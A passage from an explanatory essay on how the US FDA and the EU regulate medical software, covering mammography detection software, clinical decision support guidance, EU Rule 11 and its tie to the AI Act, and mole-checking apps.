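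These controls require more than a typical 510(k) application, which usually contains no clinical evidence. However, the FDA suggested in 2018 that if a new program has the same purpose as an older one, it may be enough to compare the two on the same set of images. Over a long series of such comparisons, performance could slip a little each time, much as surgical meshes gradually became less like their predicates.

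### Whether the software helped

Premarket approval had not guaranteed that the software was useful. *Changes in Breast Cancer Detection and Mammography Recall Rates* (Gur et al., 2004), one of the studies the FDA cited, covered 24 radiologists whose practice bought a detection program. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the purchase and 3.55 afterwards, and called back about 11.4% of women in both periods.

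The FDA also cited *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton et al., 2013), a study of older women on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Clinics using the software diagnosed more non-invasive cancers but no more invasive ones, although they caught more of the invasive ones early. They also ordered more scans and biopsies for women who turned out not to have cancer.

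The largest comparison, which the FDA's proposal did not cite, is less favourable to the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

The strictest tier kept companies paying for full reviews for two decades and still let through a product of doubtful value. Medicare paid extra for readings that used it, and most American clinics adopted it. The software likely did better in tests than in clinics partly because radiologists in a test know that someone is checking their answers. In a busy clinic they may ignore the marks, most of which are false alarms, or relax when the program marks nothing. Moving the software to Class II therefore probably gave up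 little protection.

Newer software can do much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The program also determined how many radiologists should read each scan. The FDA puts such triage software in a separate device type, so the results do not apply directly to programs that only mark images.

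The FDA's decision not to require monitoring after sale was more questionable. A professional society supported the move to Class II but asked the agency to require data from clinics once the software was on the market. The FDA refused because it had seen no warning signs in nearly 20 years and could still order studies if it needed them. But data from ordinary clinics had shown how little the software achieved, which injury reports would not have revealed. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that the FDA consider requiring such studies when it lowers the class of a device with a history of serious recalls. Detection software had no serious recalls, so this suggestion would not have covered it.

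### The attempt to exempt 84 device types

On 15 January 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), went much further. It proposed ending 510(k) review for 83 Class II device types and one unclassified type. The department had counted the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. It found no reports for some types and apparently none involving a death for others, so it concluded that review was no longer necessary.

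The list included ventilators for home use and AI software that helps an operator capture a usable medical image. Covington's *HHS Publishes Notice Exempting Devices from Premarket Review* (2021) points out that the FDA had classified the AI software only in February 2020, so people had had less than a year to report problems.

After the change of administration, HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021. FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) describes the proposal as lacking adequate scientific support and reports no evidence that HHS had consulted or even told the FDA. According to MedTech Dive, opponents included the device maker Baxter and digital health start-ups, which might have been expected to welcome less paperwork. They may have valued clearance because, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, review makes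 buyers more confident in a product. Firms that had already paid for clearance also had less to gain from an exemption than their future competitors did.

The FDA normally uses factors it set out in 1998 to decide which Class II device types to exempt. One is whether users would notice a harmful change in the device, such as a crack in a syringe, before it hurt anyone. AI software for medical images does poorly on this factor because a radiologist cannot see that an update has made a program slightly worse at spotting small tumours.

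The FDA had also cited the lack of adverse event reports when it moved detection software to Class II, but it had other evidence, kept the 510(k) review, and added special controls. HHS relied only on the number of reports and would have removed the review. Lawyers at the FDA Law Blog write that companies selling a device abroad have long argued to the FDA that few adverse events mean the device is safe, and that this argument does not succeed.

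### Why few reports prove little

The FDA receives a report only if someone notices harm, connects it with the device and files the paperwork. With detection software, each step is unlikely. A woman whose cancer the program failed to mark may learn of the cancer a year or more later. If her doctors look back at the old mammogram, they will see that a radiologist also missed the tumour, as radiologists sometimes do without any software.

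A rough calculation with Lehman and colleagues' figures shows how hard the problem is to see. Suppose clinics screen 100,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer. Radiologists would miss about 64 of the cancers without the software and about 74 with it. If the software caused the difference, ten women would be worse off, but nobody could tell which ten. Even their doctors might not suspect the software, because their missed cancers would look like the other 64.

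The number of reports can therefore stay at zero while harm continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program causes 100 harmful errors a year and that people report one in every 1,000. The FDA would receive one report every ten years on average, and the chance of receiving none in ten years would be about 37%. Over the eleven months between the classification of the image-capture software and the HHS proposal, that chance would be about 91%. A regulator would learn almost nothing about the program from eleven months without a report, and not very much from ten years without one.

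Reports are more informative about devices that fail visibly, such as ventilators that stop, than about software that advises a doctor. Comparing the software's results with what later happened to the patients gives better evidence. Fenton and colleagues could do this because American cancer registries record diagnoses whether or not anyone complains, as the Australian joint registry did with hip replacements.

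### Advice to doctors

Much medical software gives advice without reading an image. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress decided that such decision-support software is not a medical device at all if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
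- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for the recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the third criterion strictly. To meet it, software could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific answer such as a disease risk score or the name of one drug. Software for urgent decisions also failed the criterion. The FDA worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which it thought more likely when the computer offers only one.

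Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found that the final guidance did not exempt various kinds of software that a 2019 draft would have exempted. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) argued that parts of the FDA's reading were narrower than Congress intended. The guidance also gave developers a strange incentive to list worse options. If clinical guidelines supported only one antibiotic for a patient, a program that named only that drug was a device, but a program that added a worse alternative might not be.

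The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) removes most of that incentive. The FDA issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January to correct leftover wording. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and one that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours is still subject to the device rules, but the FDA now relies on the fourth criterion, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning.

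Some changes appear only in the lists of examples. In 2022 the FDA counted a program as a device if it named a specific chemotherapy drug after analysing a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. In 2026 the FDA treated a similar program as outside the device rules, provided that it matches patients to the uses on the drug's approved label. The FDA also dropped a 2022 example that counted software as a device if it identified patients with possible opioid addiction.

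The rules for images did not change, which is one reason Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) does not describe the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift. If a program summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis from guidelines, the FDA will not regulate it. If it takes the findings from the scan itself, it is a device. This boundary is easy to apply, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a program is. For example, a program that measures the size of a nodule is a device, while one that helps to choose a cancer drug may not be.

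The revision corrects a real over-classification, since a doctor can check a risk score based on a published formula. But the FDA has only decided not to enforce its rules against single-answer programs. They are not exempt, and the agency could change its mind. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment and calls this unusual for revisions of this size. The developer is also the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate. The EU requires a provider that uses the filter to register its system, but a developer relying on the FDA's decision does not have to submit anything, so the agency may never learn that a badly designed program exists.

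### Rule 11

In the EU, software that advises doctors is much harder to keep out of the higher tiers. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most Class I devices certify their own products, while the other classes need a notified body. Under the older law, most stand-alone software was in Class I. Rule 11 of the new regulation moved much of it up:

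- Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in Class IIa.
- It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
- It is in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs and a change could put the patient in immediate danger.
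- All other software is in Class I.

The first line covers most software that doctors use to make decisions about patients. The class depends on how bad the consequences of a decision could be, but not on how likely the software is to cause them or whether the doctor can easily check the software's reasoning. A program that ranks hay fever medicines for a doctor is not a device in the US if it shows the reasons for its ranking, but it is probably in Class IIa in the EU.

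| Software | US, 2022 guidance | US, 2026 guidance | EU, Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks hay fever medicines for a doctor and shows its reasons | Not a device | Not a device | Class IIa |
| Names one suitable antibiotic for a doctor | Device | Device, rules not enforced | Class IIa or higher |
| Predicts long-term heart risk from routine measurements | Device | Device, rules not enforced | Class IIa or higher |
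| Marks suspicious spots on a mammogram | Device, Class II | Device, Class II | Class IIa or higher |

The change is expensive for small developers. In Koen Cobbaert's estimate, the outside audits and document review total roughly €77,000 to €114,000 in the first year for a 100-person firm. A firm with Class I software still needs a quality management system but does not have to pay an outside body to audit it.

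Certification has also been slow. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade body, manufacturers reported that it took 13 to 18 months on average under the new regulation, and about half expected to make the EU a lower priority for launching new devices. Some also planned to withdraw older products. The trade body wanted lighter rules, and because its survey covered devices of every kind, it does not show how much of this was due to Rule 11. But when EU lawmakers extended the deadlines in 2023, one reason they gave was that notified bodies did not have enough capacity to certify all the older devices in time.

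Under that extension, a firm that had certified its own software before May 2021 can keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it applied to a notified body in time. It loses this right if it significantly changes the software's design or purpose. This gives the firm a reason to put off improving old software, as the AI Act's transition rule may for boiler makers.

### The link to the AI Act

Rule 11 also determines which medical software falls into the AI Act's high-risk tier. Article 6(1) of the Act ties high-risk status to the outside assessment that device law requires, so software that uses AI is high-risk if Rule 11 puts it in Class IIa or above. Class I software normally is not high-risk by this route.

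One phrase in Rule 11 therefore subjects a hay fever program that uses AI to duties under two laws, and neither law makes those duties depend on whether the program is likely to hurt anyone. The link between the two laws also helps explain why medical devices made up most of the high-risk projects that Hauer and colleagues counted in Germany.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would change both steps. It would rewrite Rule 11 to tie a program's class more closely to how serious the patient's situation is and to leave more software in Class I. It would also move the device laws to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that, as with machinery, any high-risk duties for medical AI would have to come through device law.

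Neither change takes effect unless Parliament and the governments agree on it, and until then the existing link remains in place. The second change will probably be harder to pass, because the governments rejected a similar change for product laws in general during the Digital Omnibus talks.

A better Rule 11 would take harmless software out of both tiers at once, because the AI Act uses the classification in device law. Moving the device laws to Section B would reduce the duties on all medical AI, including the programs that most need them, unless the Commission added good replacements to device law.

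### An app that checks moles

Suppose a company makes a phone app that analyses a photo of a mole and tells the user whether it looks suspicious. In the US, the app is a device under both the 2022 and the 2026 guidance. The FDA treats a photo as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the user took it for another reason. Both texts list software that examines skin lesions as an example of a device. The app would also fail the third criterion because it advises a patient, not a health professional.

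The app's class is a separate question from whether it is a device. In 2011 the FDA approved MelaFind, an imaging system that helped dermatologists assess moles, as a Class III device. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route, which put it in Class II. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and indicates to a family doctor whether to refer the patient. The FDA also required further testing after sale in groups poorly represented in the original studies. The company with the phone app might be able to use a device like DermaSensor as its predicate, but the technology and the users differ, so it would more likely need its own De Novo request with clinical data.

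The strict classification has not always kept weak apps off the US market. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect signs of melanoma.

In the EU, the company could once have certified the app itself as a Class I device. Rule 11 now prevents this, because people would use the result to decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer about melanoma could lead to death. Read literally, the rule puts the app in Class III, though a notified body might accept a lower class if the app only recommends seeing a doctor. Either way, the app needs a notified body, and if it uses AI, it is high-risk under the AI Act.

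Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Risk of Skin Cancer in Adults*, reviewed nine studies of six such apps and found the studies small and of poor quality. Two of the apps, SkinScan and SkinVision, were on sale in Europe as Class I devices. SkinScan missed all five melanomas in the only study of it. SkinVision correctly flagged 80% of cancerous or precancerous lesions and correctly cleared 78% of the rest.

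If 1,000 people with worrying moles used an app as accurate as SkinVision, and 30 of them had melanoma, it would wrongly reassure six of the 30 and raise false alarms for 213 of the others, so only about one alarm in ten would be right. Some of the six might never have seen a doctor anyway, and the app might lead others to go sooner, so a mediocre app is not necessarily worse than none. But a user cannot work out any of this from the screen, and someone it wrongly reassures may not find out until the cancer has spread.

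This evidence favours stricter treatment of mole apps, and the two systems largely agree on that. Europe's old rule put the apps in too low a risk class, and Rule 11 corrected that. The AI Act's duties could also help, especially the requirement that training data represent the people the system is for, because an app trained mostly on photos of pale skin may do worse on dark skin.

The evidence doesn't support treating the hay fever program the same way. A doctor can check its recommendation against a guideline in a minute, and the worst likely outcome is another week of symptoms. The American approach seems better for this kind of software, though the FDA could defend it more easily if developers had to register the programs it leaves alone. The Commission's revision of Rule 11 could bring the EU closer to the same result. If the rule classifies software by how serious the patient's condition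 is, hay fever advice can move down to Class I, while the mole app stays in its current class because melanoma is serious.
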